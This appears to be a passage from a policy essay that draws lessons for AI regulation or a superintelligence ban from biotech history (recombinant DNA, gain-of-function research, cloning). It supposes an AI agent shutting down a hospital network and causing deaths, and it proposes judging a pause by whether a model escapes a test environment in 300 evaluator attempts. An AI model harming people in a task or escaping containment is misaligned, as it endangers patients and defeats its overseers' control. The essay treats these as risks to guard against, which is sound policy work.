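Motives are a poor test of whether a warning is true. In 2015 Edward Lanphier had a commercial reason to oppose embryo editing, but the technique was unsafe. Motives matter more in judging the proposed remedy. A rule that lets outside inspectors into Anthropic's offices would burden Anthropic, whereas a rule that stops every developer at today's level of capability would protect whichever one is ahead.

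### If a serious accident occurs

The precedents suggest that if an AI agent shut down a hospital network for several days in 2027 and patients died, officials would first use the powers they already had. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some virus research about four months after the first laboratory accident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models within days of their release, although no such disaster had occurred.

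New laws would probably follow proposals that already existed. After the accidents of 2014, officials largely adopted critics' existing plan to halt research on altered viruses, even though the accidents did not involve such viruses. An accident with an ordinary AI product could likewise lead to limits on frontier training if campaigners for those limits were the best prepared. The response would also depend on where the system came from. If it ran on a Chinese model, Congress might restrict only Chinese models.

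Fist and Khan worry that politicians under pressure would choose badly, and give a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. The ban would slow research but also stop people from using AI for other things. Because many businesses already depend on AI, officials might instead suspend a few models and require tests for the rest. A larger disaster could make much stronger measures possible, but perhaps only briefly. According to Hatz's review, governments seriously discussed giving up control of atomic weapons in the years after 1944, before Cold War rivalry ended the talks.

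### If fears ease while profits grow

If by 2028 nothing worse than the Hugging Face breach has happened, outside tests look reassuring and AI profits have multiplied, the situation would resemble that of recombinant DNA research after 1977. Congress would probably lose interest in strict bills, and federal testing might stay voluntary or fade away. State laws could last longer. Some companies might come to value them because they would know what to expect, as Biogen valued the rules in Cambridge.

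But the reassurance would be less reliable than it was for biologists. They kept using much the same strain of *E. coli*, so evidence about it remained useful. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a good record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

After 2017 the rules on gain-of-function research were lenient, and the public could see little of how officials applied them. This quiet period ended when people began to suspect that a laboratory had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and the agencies had few ways to show that they had been careful. AI companies that want to avoid a ban would be wise to keep publishing their safety tests after people stop asking for them.

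### Lessons for those who want regulation

People who want regulation without a ban should name the activity they are worried about. Berg's group asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment, while under the gain-of-function policy of 2026 scientists had to guess whether a risk was "substantial". Fist and Khan suggest identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and setting measurable thresholds for them. During a pause, companies could then move staff and computing power to safety work or practical uses of AI.

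A pause also needs a condition for ending that somebody can check. For example, a company might resume training once its latest model had failed to escape from a test environment in 300 attempts run by outside evaluators. By the 3/*n* rule, the escape rate could still be as high as about 1 percent per attempt, so the evaluators would also need to limit what an escaped model could reach. They would have to revise the test as models improved, and a regulator should have a quick procedure for making such revisions. The NIH's first guidelines lacked one.

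### Lessons for those who want a ban

Supporters of a ban have even more reason to define it narrowly. Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning a child, but no ban passed because one side insisted that it also cover cloning embryos for research. A ban on superintelligence could fail the same way if its wording also covered ordinary AI products, as the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill might. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by letting people keep using existing models and exempting research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

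They should also have a text ready before an accident, and protect the government's ability to enforce it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the power to restrain AI as chips spread and training methods improve, perhaps without noticing. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, with measures that impose relatively little burden now. Tracking advanced chips would be an obvious start, because it commits nobody to a ban but would be difficult to do later.

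A president can reverse an executive order, so a lasting ban would need a statute and probably a treaty. China is unlikely to sign one that preserves an American lead. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up that lead, and propose that the two countries run the agreement together.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence may find it hardest to say when the ban would end. The 2025 statement against superintelligence called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". A similar consensus on germline editing has been pending since 2015. Some supporters would accept an indefinite wait, but legislators who want only a temporary halt will ask who decides when there is a consensus.
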